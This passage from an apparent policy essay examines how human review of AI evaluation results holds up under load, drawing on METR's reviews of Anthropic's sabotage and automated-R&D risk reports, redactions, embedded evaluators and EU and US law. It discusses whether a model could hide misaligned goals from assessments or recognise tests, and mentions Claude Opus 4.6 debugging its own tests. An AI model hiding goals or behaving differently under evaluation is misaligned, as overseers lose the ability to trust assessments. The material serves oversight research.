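| 34 | 97% | 33 |
| 40 | 114% | Grows every week |

Going from 32 to 34 requests a week adds 6% to the work but more than triples the wait, because reviewers can't save idle hours for later. When five extra results arrive together, the team can clear them only with its spare capacity. At 28 requests a week, it can handle seven more, so the backlog is gone within a week. At 34, it can handle only one more, so the same five results take about five weeks to clear. At 40, the backlog grows by five results every week.

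Real queues may be worse than this, because evaluation results tend to arrive in bunches before a launch. That is also when people are most likely to skip review because of a long wait. Anthropic's staff were under time pressure when they had Claude Opus 4.6 debug its own tests.

### Provisional use

Under this plan, 36 of the 40 results can influence decisions before anyone has fully reviewed them. Provisional use limits this by letting a team act on a result immediately, but only to make one reversible change, and the permission lapses on a set date unless a reviewer has checked the result by then. The record names the change, the checkpoint to return to, the date, and the person who will undo the change if the review doesn't happen in time.

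Many of these permissions can lapse harmlessly. If an engineer used a score to choose which experiment to run overnight, nobody needs that score two weeks later. If a team still relies on a result as the expiry date approaches, it has to ask for a review. Reviewers also learn from these requests which results have turned out to matter.

If a raw result led the developer to add safeguards, those safeguards should stay in place after the result's lapse date until somebody clears the model. Otherwise a short backlog in the review team would be enough to remove them.

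Provisional use of a result fails when later work depends on it before it has been reviewed. Suppose that on 3 March an unchecked score suggests that some new training data makes a model more honest. The team keeps the data, with a review due by 17 March. Undoing the change on 4 March would cost $5,000. By 17 March the team has trained two more checkpoints on the data and tuned several settings to suit it, and another team is using the new score as its baseline. Undoing the change would now cost $150,000 and take three weeks, but the record still lists it as reversible. If the reviewer then finds a fault in the scorer, everyone involved has a reason to ask for an extension.

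The mistake was to set the deadline by the calendar alone, without considering the cost of undoing the change. Under the review rule, a $2,300 review was not worthwhile when that cost was $5,000. At $150,000, with the same chances of error and detection, the review's expected benefit is $6,000. The review became worthwhile when the cost of undoing the change passed $57,500, which may have happened on 8 March.

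The review deadline should therefore come earlier as more work depends on the result. A script can follow the links in the provenance record and move a result to the front of the queue when a second team builds on it, or when the estimated cost of undoing the change passes the break-even figure. Anything derived from a provisional result should have the same expiry date, so that the second team knows its baseline could expire. The developer should also allow only one extension, because unlimited extensions would let teams keep using a result without review.

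### What happens to reviewers under load

The best evidence on how a large increase in AI-produced work affects human review comes from software development rather than evaluations. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief wanted AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go in) per engineer. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

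| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. Because there were so many more pull requests, the number with a human comment rose by about two thirds on these figures. But the number with no human review rose about ninefold.

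He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. For example, developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before. But the researchers warn that such measures are coarse and miss many defects. The company they studied was also unusually keen on AI, so others may see smaller effects. The steady rate of reversals is less reassuring for evaluations, because faulty code often breaks something that a user notices, whereas a wrong pass rate can sit in a system card without causing any visible failure.

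A review gate can be overloaded for years without anyone noticing. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment, which a creditor can win when the debtor doesn't respond. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), trained law students checked such cases against the legal requirements and took an average of 14.1 minutes per case. Of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and another 10% should have led to a smaller award. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects of the most serious kind, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements that the researchers checked.

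*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of overload "oversight saturation" and describes how repeated approval requests make reviewers less careful until they review by reflex. Automation bias makes the problem worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them, and notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

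*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Many approval forms also make objecting more work, requiring one click to approve and a page of explanation to object. A developer could require reviewers to write a few sentences either way.

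Reviewers also can't reliably tell when they have missed something. Dissanayake and colleagues told their 36 participants that the automated checks covered only basic functions, but in 79% of the tasks where participants missed a hidden defect, they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found and fixed the defect, though some of the extra time will have gone into the repair. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, but these groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

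A visible failure seems to sharpen attention, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a single warning about a faulty scorer won't keep reviewers alert for a month.

### AI help for the reviewer

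AI assistance can make review faster and more accurate if it directs people to evidence they can check. Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without an AI assistant, which gave a recommendation on each legal requirement and linked it to the relevant passage or table. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest on requirements that otherwise meant searching through many pages, and errors on one of these fell by 62%. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they followed some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have avoided. The students had up to ten minutes per case, so the effect could be different for a court attorney with four minutes.

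Checking the work of an AI agent may be harder. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a new interface for checking an agent's answers that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster than with the old interface, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

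Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues whose results agree with the court study's. Highlighting the important passages in legal complaints cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither reading time nor quality. For evaluation results, this is another reason to make an AI scanner cite the message behind every flag. If the scanner only writes a paragraph concluding that the run looks sound, the reviewer has nothing to check.

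AI reviewers give less varied criticism than a human panel. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of humans. But one AI and one human overlapped only 5.1% of the time, and 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. An AI reviewer is therefore a useful addition to two human readers of a threshold result, but three AI reviewers would tend to repeat each other.

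Accuracy alone doesn't show how much human review an AI system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. A developer choosing between two AI graders should run this comparison on its own transcripts, because the slightly less accurate grader may save more reviewing time.

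### Measuring whether a gate works

The invented developer already counts how often a review changes a decision, and plants faulty results to test its reviewers. The table adds four other measures:

| Measure | Warning sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews that change a conclusion | Close to zero for months | The results may really be sound |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Low, or falling late in the day | The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
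| Serious errors found after approval | Several with the same cause | Few may surface if nobody looks again |
| Sound results that reviewers reject | Teams start avoiding the gate | Someone has to recheck the rejections |
| Time to decision, for the median and the slowest tenth | The slowest tenth lengthens | Approving without reading shortens it |
| Provisional results reviewed by their date | Repeated extensions | Teams may request reviews only for results they expect to pass |

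The first measure is hard to interpret alone. Organisers of the AI conference AAAI-26 supplied AI reviews alongside the human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 13.8% of survey respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't. But 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, so a review can be useful even if it doesn't change the reader's judgement.

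Planted errors help tell these apart. Suppose the reviewers in the invented example find errors in four of 100 real results and catch eight of 20 planted ones. If planted and real errors are equally hard to spot, the reviewers catch about 40%, so the 100 results probably contained about ten errors, of which the reviewers missed about six. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate, since the true detection rate could be from about 19% to 64%. Even so, the developer now has measured values for two of the guesses in its review rule, though the loss is still mostly a guess.

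The planted results have to look like real ones and stay out of real decisions, so someone outside the review team should keep a list of them and remove each one as soon as the reviewer has responded. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests such tests, along with tracking how acceptance rates shift as reviewers tire. It also recommends rotating people between tasks and removing targets for output volume. Removing those targets may be the hardest change for a company to accept, because volume is easy to count. The software company that He and colleagues studied officially measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which kept rising while human reviewers commented on a shrinking share of them.

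## What outside reviewers and the law can check

A company that plants faulty results can measure how many its own reviewers catch, but the public has to take the company's word for the number. Outside reviewers have less to lose if a launch is delayed. They can also bring their own evidence and, if the company lets them, publish what they find.

### What an outside evaluator needs

Suppose the invented developer wants to write in its next system card that an independent evaluator confirmed the decision about checkpoint 7. The claim in the decision record is only that, under plan 41, the developer must act as though the model meets the 40% threshold. The evaluator can confirm this by checking the plan's date and the two totals, 79 and 84 passes. Confirming that the model is dangerous would take much more work, and a reader of the system card could easily assume she had done it. The card should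 therefore quote the exact claim she reviewed.

She also needs the raw evidence. With only a summary, she could check little beyond the arithmetic, such as whether 79 out of 200 is 39.5%. With the transcripts, she can judge whether the 14 rejected passes deserved rejection, and with the log of starts, she can ask whether the twelve crashes were really crashes. Reading all 212 transcripts at ten minutes each would take her about 35 hours, so an evaluator with two working days would get through fewer than half.

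An evaluator's independence depends partly on who pays her. But even an unpaid evaluator may want the same company's data next year, which gives her a reason to be lenient.

Finally, an outside reviewer needs to be free to publish. Suppose that 30 of 100 outside reviews find a serious problem, and that companies veto half of those 30. The public then sees 85 reviews, of which 70 (82%) are favourable, compared with 70% of all 100. Each published review is as sound as before, but together they make the industry look better than it is. If evaluators could always announce that a review had taken place, even when they couldn't publish it, readers would at least know that 15 were missing.

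### METR's first two reviews in 2026

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk documents in 2026, with different access each time. The first was the Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6. For that review, published in March as *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and answered more than two dozen questions.

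Besides agreeing that the risk was very low but not negligible, METR graded the supporting claims one by one. A "significant" issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's conclusion, and a "critical" one would make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues, but several significant ones, including in three of Anthropic's four main claims:

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour of the argument | METR's view of the claim |
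|---|---|---|
| Models trained with current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly agrees |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning, together with safeguards, make ambitious harmful actions very difficult | Significant issues | Agrees |

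METR's uncertainty about whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals matters because finding no evidence of dangerous goals is much less reassuring if a model can hide them. METR was concerned that the assessment relied heavily on artificial scenarios without a deep analysis of whether the model recognised them as tests.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. The main evidence was a small survey of employees, and METR doubted that it would reliably catch worrying new capabilities. Anthropic had also made few predictions that a test could prove wrong, such as which long tasks the model would fail. It had not said how much or what kind of misbehaviour would count against its conclusion. The invented plan 41 avoids this problem by fixing its rule in advance.

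The private material made METR's opinion more favourable on some points and less favourable on others. METR at first had a significant issue with the information about Anthropic's scan of its training environments for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. Anthropic then shared more results and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. People had reviewed those environments and found nothing more worrying than in the rest, so METR reduced the issue to a minor one. But Anthropic's public argument also relied on the similarity between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. METR concluded from private details about the changes in scale and training, and from its own uncertain measurements, that the older model's behaviour offered no strong assurance about the newer one. Anthropic also told METR privately about flaws in one experiment.

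An outsider with only the public report could have found the gaps in reasoning but not these facts.

METR's second review, in May, was harsher. It covered the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. There, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any domain. Most of the company's autonomy tests could no longer rule much out, so the conclusion rested mainly on the survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

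METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few participants, overly coarse answer options, and poor framing. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The miscount makes little statistical difference. If all 16 people had answered "no", the share of similar staff who would answer "yes" could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. With 15 answers, the limit is 18%. But the miscount suggests that nobody had compared the summary with the original answers, which is an easy check. The coarseness of the answers is a bigger problem, because a researcher who says that a model can't fully replace a junior colleague may mean that it is useless or that it does 80% of the colleague's work. METR also pointed out that Anthropic's argument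 didn't account for the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research long before fully automating it.

METR still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but for reasons that weren't in Anthropic's report. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model could not do R&D in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated R&D in any of them. Given only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. In March, METR had similarly said that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks with no major incident.

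Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model. Its decision seems to have been right, but the argument behind it was weak, and the next model's team should not copy an argument just because the previous release went well. A decision record can help readers judge the argument separately from the outcome if it lists the evidence that existed on the day of the decision and dates anything learned later.

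In both cases METR reviewed the document it first received and a revised version, and it expected Anthropic to update the public text along the lines of the revision. For the R&D section, it advised readers to use the review of the original. This is good practice because if a company can correct its draft before the only published review, the public learns that the final text is sound but not how much correction it needed.

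### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after seeing its feedback.

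The Next Web considered the most serious disclosure to be the unfiltered contractor chats, which Anthropic reported in a different section, on chemical and biological weapons. Neither METR review covered that section. If a company calls a report "externally reviewed", readers should therefore ask which sections the reviewers covered.

METR's other review, on automated R&D, led to a disagreement over a number. Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

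METR had seen a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

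The estimate was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. The public wording still had some basis, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high. The bigger fault was leaving out that the company considered a crossing plausible, because an early-warning threshold is meant to flag that possibility. Until February, Anthropic's policy treated a threshold as crossed unless the company could show otherwise. Under a rule like that, the private wording would probably have been enough to trigger the threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

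In reply, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, and he promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. The company's position had already begun to change in the documents it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public:

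| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public Risk Report | AI has not yet made research faster by a factor of two |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met it |

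The dates of the two filings come from Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, and the wording comes from Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based its final determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner points out that this can be consistent with the system card, which covers only one model, because the filing is about where the company expects its research to go.

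A provenance record should therefore keep these claims separate. Otherwise someone could cite the system card a year later as evidence that Anthropic had not met the threshold in November.

The order of these events doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind. The company first warned investors three days before METR published, but it must have read METR's work before then to redact it.

Even with unusual access, METR published its opinion 113 days after the date of the models it described. If progress was about twice as fast as before, those 113 days brought as much progress as more than seven months at the earlier pace. A review this slow can correct the public account and improve the next report, but it comes too late to affect how a company uses the models it covers.

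### What the redactions removed

On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of how much AI was accelerating R&D at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees.

Anthropic gave METR a great deal of data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of its access, which also mentions the limits. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

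METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The effect is clearest in the estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. The main public support for this estimate is an index of benchmark scores that had been growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

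Outsiders were able to debate these figures. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had not redacted.

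Ord and METR could both be right, and a reader can't decide between them. Ord may have found a real weakness in the public evidence, but if METR relied mainly on other evidence, fixing that weakness might hardly change its estimate. The redactions therefore make METR's findings harder to refute or confirm.

They also obscure what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that about 80% of it was due to AI, but most of the reasoning behind that figure is missing. If research is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. Whether Anthropic had met its threshold could depend on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part that AI causes. thezvi quotes the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thought after reading the report and the policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

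Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. McCandlish said publicly that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk giving others "a roadmap" for speeding up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off, though it was still weighing the arguments.

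METR said the public now had to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal". Its agreement with Anthropic did not allow it to publish the redacted passages. It could disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report, and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

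Anthropic's safety argument is serious, since a precise account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to every competitor. But the company was also about to sell shares to the public, and an outsider can't tell which passages it removed for safety and which for business. McCandlish, as Responsible Scaling Officer, also helps decide whether Anthropic has crossed its own thresholds, so he was defending redactions to evidence about a decision he helps make.

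METR's March review shows how to make redactions easier to trust. METR examined what kind of information Anthropic had removed from five passages, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the company had struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether any of the missing text affected METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four of the passages as intellectual property. METR thought that one of these was commercially sensitive instead, and that some information from one passage could have been public. But it judged all five redactions reasonable and said that the missing text had little influence on its conclusions. Readers could therefore largely ignore these gaps, unlike the ones in November, which they knew mattered.

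The invented developer could go further in its contract with an outside evaluator:

- Each redaction carries one of two labels, "safety" or "commercial". A third person, whom both sides have chosen beforehand, settles disputes about the label.
- A second evaluator reads the full report and publishes only whether the evidence supports the conclusions.
- The developer publishes the hash of the full report, so that nobody can later change what the evaluator wrote.
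- Commercial redactions expire after 18 months unless the developer gives a new reason. Information about how a company trained last year's model usually loses value quickly.

A second evaluator would help most in a case like METR's, because much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Thezvi suggests that Congress obtain the full report, and endorses the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then judge the evidence without making it public, but they would need expert help. The threat of a subpoena might also make companies less willing to give evaluators access.

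### Evaluators who stay

METR's assessment had a fixed end date. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for embedding evaluators in the leading AI companies and named METR as a suitable one. ETV Bharat reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI also supported independent evaluators with access like an employee's. By 20 October, Anthropic had published a post about its plans for independent evaluators. Jurkovic and colleagues noted that day that they had not had the level of access the post described. OpenAI's agreements with four assessors followed in November.

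The clearest advantage of an embedded evaluator is being able to raise questions before a company publishes. An embedded evaluator could have read the private August estimate while Anthropic was drafting the public one, and asked why the word "plausible" was missing from the draft. Someone who is there every week can also see which tests a company ran but never mentioned, while a visiting reviewer mostly sees what the company has prepared.

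The number of evaluators limits how much they can check. METR's team had about 27 person-weeks, or 1,100 hours. Even if they had spent all of it reading, at ten minutes per transcript they would have finished about 6,600. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Embedded evaluators will therefore have to sample, and the developer shouldn't choose the sample. They could draw it at random from the complete log and reserve some hours for runs relevant to a threshold.

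People who work inside a company for a long time find it harder to stay independent. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, though it uses computing credit from AI companies for its evaluations, research and engineering. A company that can end an evaluator's access has influence over the evaluator even if it pays nothing. Long contact also weakens an outsider's main advantage, because after a year among the same colleagues, an evaluator may share the assumption she was supposed to question.

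A contract can reduce both problems. It could guarantee the evaluator access for a fixed term, so that the company may not end access early over an unwelcome finding, and let the evaluator say publicly if the company does so anyway. Replacing part of the team each year would bring in people who haven't yet got used to how the company works. New people need time to learn, so replacing everyone at once would lose more than it gained.

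Embedded evaluators could usefully verify a developer's claims about delays, as a dispute over Anthropic shows. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. Safety research is also exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research.

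An embedded evaluator could answer most of this. The training cluster's records show when a large run began, and earlier planning documents show when the company meant to start it. For the 14-day wait, the evaluator could randomly sample jobs that used the new model and judge whether each was really safety work. The evaluator could report only that the delay was real and that, say, three of 100 sampled jobs broke the rule, without publishing anything about how Anthropic trains models.

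*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, describes such arrangements on a scale of AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Readers could use such a label to judge how much weight to give a favourable verdict. METR's assessment went much deeper than most outside testing, but it lasted eleven weeks and the company decided what data to hand over, so it was far from the top of the scale. Embedding reviewers makes the checking more continuous, but the checking resists deception only if they can also access the records without asking the people they are checking.

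### What the law requires

Anthropic agreed to all of METR's reviews and could have refused them. A law can require a developer to keep records and show them to someone else.

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that put a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market to document how they tested it and what they found, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. For models already on the market by then, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also evaluate it with up-to-date methods and document its adversarial testing. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Act doesn't require regular outside audits, but the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

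A Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies. For models with systemic risk, signatories keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model reaches the market. They also have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe enough or they searched early enough and found nobody qualified.

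Signatories send the AI Office a report on each such model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what the test looked like, but not to check the score. In the invented evaluation, 14 of the 200 scored runs were illegitimate passes, and a random sample of five would include at least one of them only about 31% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should do so when a result is near a threshold.

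California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't require an audit, so a developer that involved no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that.

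SB 53 also lets a developer redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety from the documents it has to publish. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions. The rule covers the developer's own compliance documents, so it wouldn't automatically extend to a report such as METR's.

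New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will also require large developers to publish a safety framework and to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours.

These laws mostly cover whether a developer tested, kept records and told the truth about them. They largely let the developer decide how much evidence justifies a conclusion. A survey of 16 employees could appear in a compliant report if the developer described it accurately. To challenge the conclusion, a regulator would need an argument like the one METR made in May, and staff able to make it.

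Securities law has also prompted disclosures, although nobody wrote it with AI evaluations in mind. Anthropic's statement that it had met its R&D threshold appeared in a filing for investors. Tech Trenches notes that a prospectus filed on 26 October already mentioned a decision to postpone pretraining of the company's next model by more than a month. The blog is sceptical of Anthropic's announcement but accepts that the company did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But investors mainly need to know what could affect the value of their shares, so a dangerous capability with little effect on revenue might get only a general warning.

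The White House accord between the US government and leading AI companies is voluntary. It fits the Trump administration's approach of encouraging the companies to police themselves on safety. A company that departs from the accord breaks no law, and an evaluator who relied on it for access could not enforce it.

Amodei's proposal of 30 November would go further than the accord or the laws described here. He wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Outside evaluators could use that time, but might need all of it. METR's work at Anthropic took 78 days, so a 60-day wait would end before a review of that depth was complete, and a 90-day wait would leave only 12 days to negotiate redactions.

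## Correcting, expiring and withdrawing evidence

METR's review at Anthropic took 78 days, and a developer may replace a model during a review that long. The review's findings can then be accurate for the model tested but outdated for the current one. Internal results can become outdated in the same way. The developer only has to stop applying an outdated result to the current model, but when a result turns out to have been wrong from the start, the developer also has to find everything that relied on it.

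### Why accepted results go stale

| What changed | Invented example | What the old score still supports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Another month of training turns checkpoint 7 into checkpoint 8 | Claims about checkpoint 7 |
| Harness | A new version handles long tasks better | A lower bound on what the model can do |
| Safeguards | An update to a filter misses requests in some languages | Capability scores from tests with the safeguards off, but no claim about the filter |
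| Use | A customer connects the model to laboratory equipment | Claims about the earlier uses |
| Test | An engineer finds that the scorer rejects correct answers | Nothing, until someone has rescored the runs |

A finding that a model is dangerous usually remains valid for as long as its weights exist, but a finding that it is below a threshold can become outdated without any change to the model, because people keep discovering better harnesses and prompts. The invented developer therefore sets every decision that clears a model to expire after 90 days.

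When a result expires, its tag drops from "accepted" to "checked". The record is still sound, but nobody may use it for a current claim without a new approval.

### The Evidence Validity Register

Retesting everything after every change would be safe but unaffordable. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes limiting the work to evidence that the change could affect. R-BED, a preprint from 5 November by an independent researcher, sets out a method for deciding whether an organisation should deploy an AI system. Part of it is an Evidence Validity Register, in which each entry records:

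- the claim, the test behind it, and where to find the traces
- the exact configuration tested, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data, controls and monitoring
- the test conditions, the date, the uncertainty and the owner
- a date for review and, optionally, a hard expiry date
- the events that would invalidate the evidence (compulsory for high-consequence claims) and the reassessment they would require
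- whether an authorisation depends on the evidence, which components the evidence depends on, and how strongly.

When a component changes, the register combines the strength of the dependency with the size of the change:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

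"No effect" means someone only records the change. "Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can't support new decisions until the team reruns the test, though it may support an existing authorisation until a set deadline. "Invalid" evidence no longer supports the claim, which becomes unresolved again.

Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds. Four pieces of evidence support its authorisation. After a major model update, one is invalid, one needs a retest, one needs review, and the fourth is unaffected. The claim that a server blocks oversized refunds becomes unresolved. The register only flags this, and whoever authorised the agent has to reconsider the decision and choose what to do.

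Nobody has tested the register in practice, as its author acknowledges. The only software for it is a demonstration script that applies the table to invented data. It is also unknown how much work it would take to keep such records for hundreds of results.

The weakest point is probably the label for the size of a change, because someone has to choose it. A short round of training can considerably alter a model's refusals, and a team that wants to avoid a retest has a reason to call it minor. For threshold claims, the invented developer treats any change to the weights as major. Small changes also add up. If each patch had a 2% chance of making a result misleading, 30 patches would have a 45% chance of doing so, even if every one counted as "no effect". Srivastava acknowledges this gap and leaves each organisation to set its own limit.

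R-BED mostly lists components of a deployed system. A developer using the register for evaluations should add the harness, the task set and the scorer.

### Fourteen results, five claims and one decision

In April, the invented developer repairs the loophole in scorer 11 and calls the new version scorer 12. On 6 May, in decision 23, the developer clears a later model, checkpoint 9, which passed 75 of 200 runs (37.5%). On 16 June, an engineer reading a random transcript notices that scorer 12 rejects correct answers if they include a unit, so it marks "5 ml" wrong when the expected answer is "5".

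1. She searches the provenance records for every scoring activity that used scorer 12, and finds 14 results.
2. She follows the links forward from those results. Four of them support five claims, and decision 23 relies on one of the claims. Nothing currently in force depends on the other ten results.
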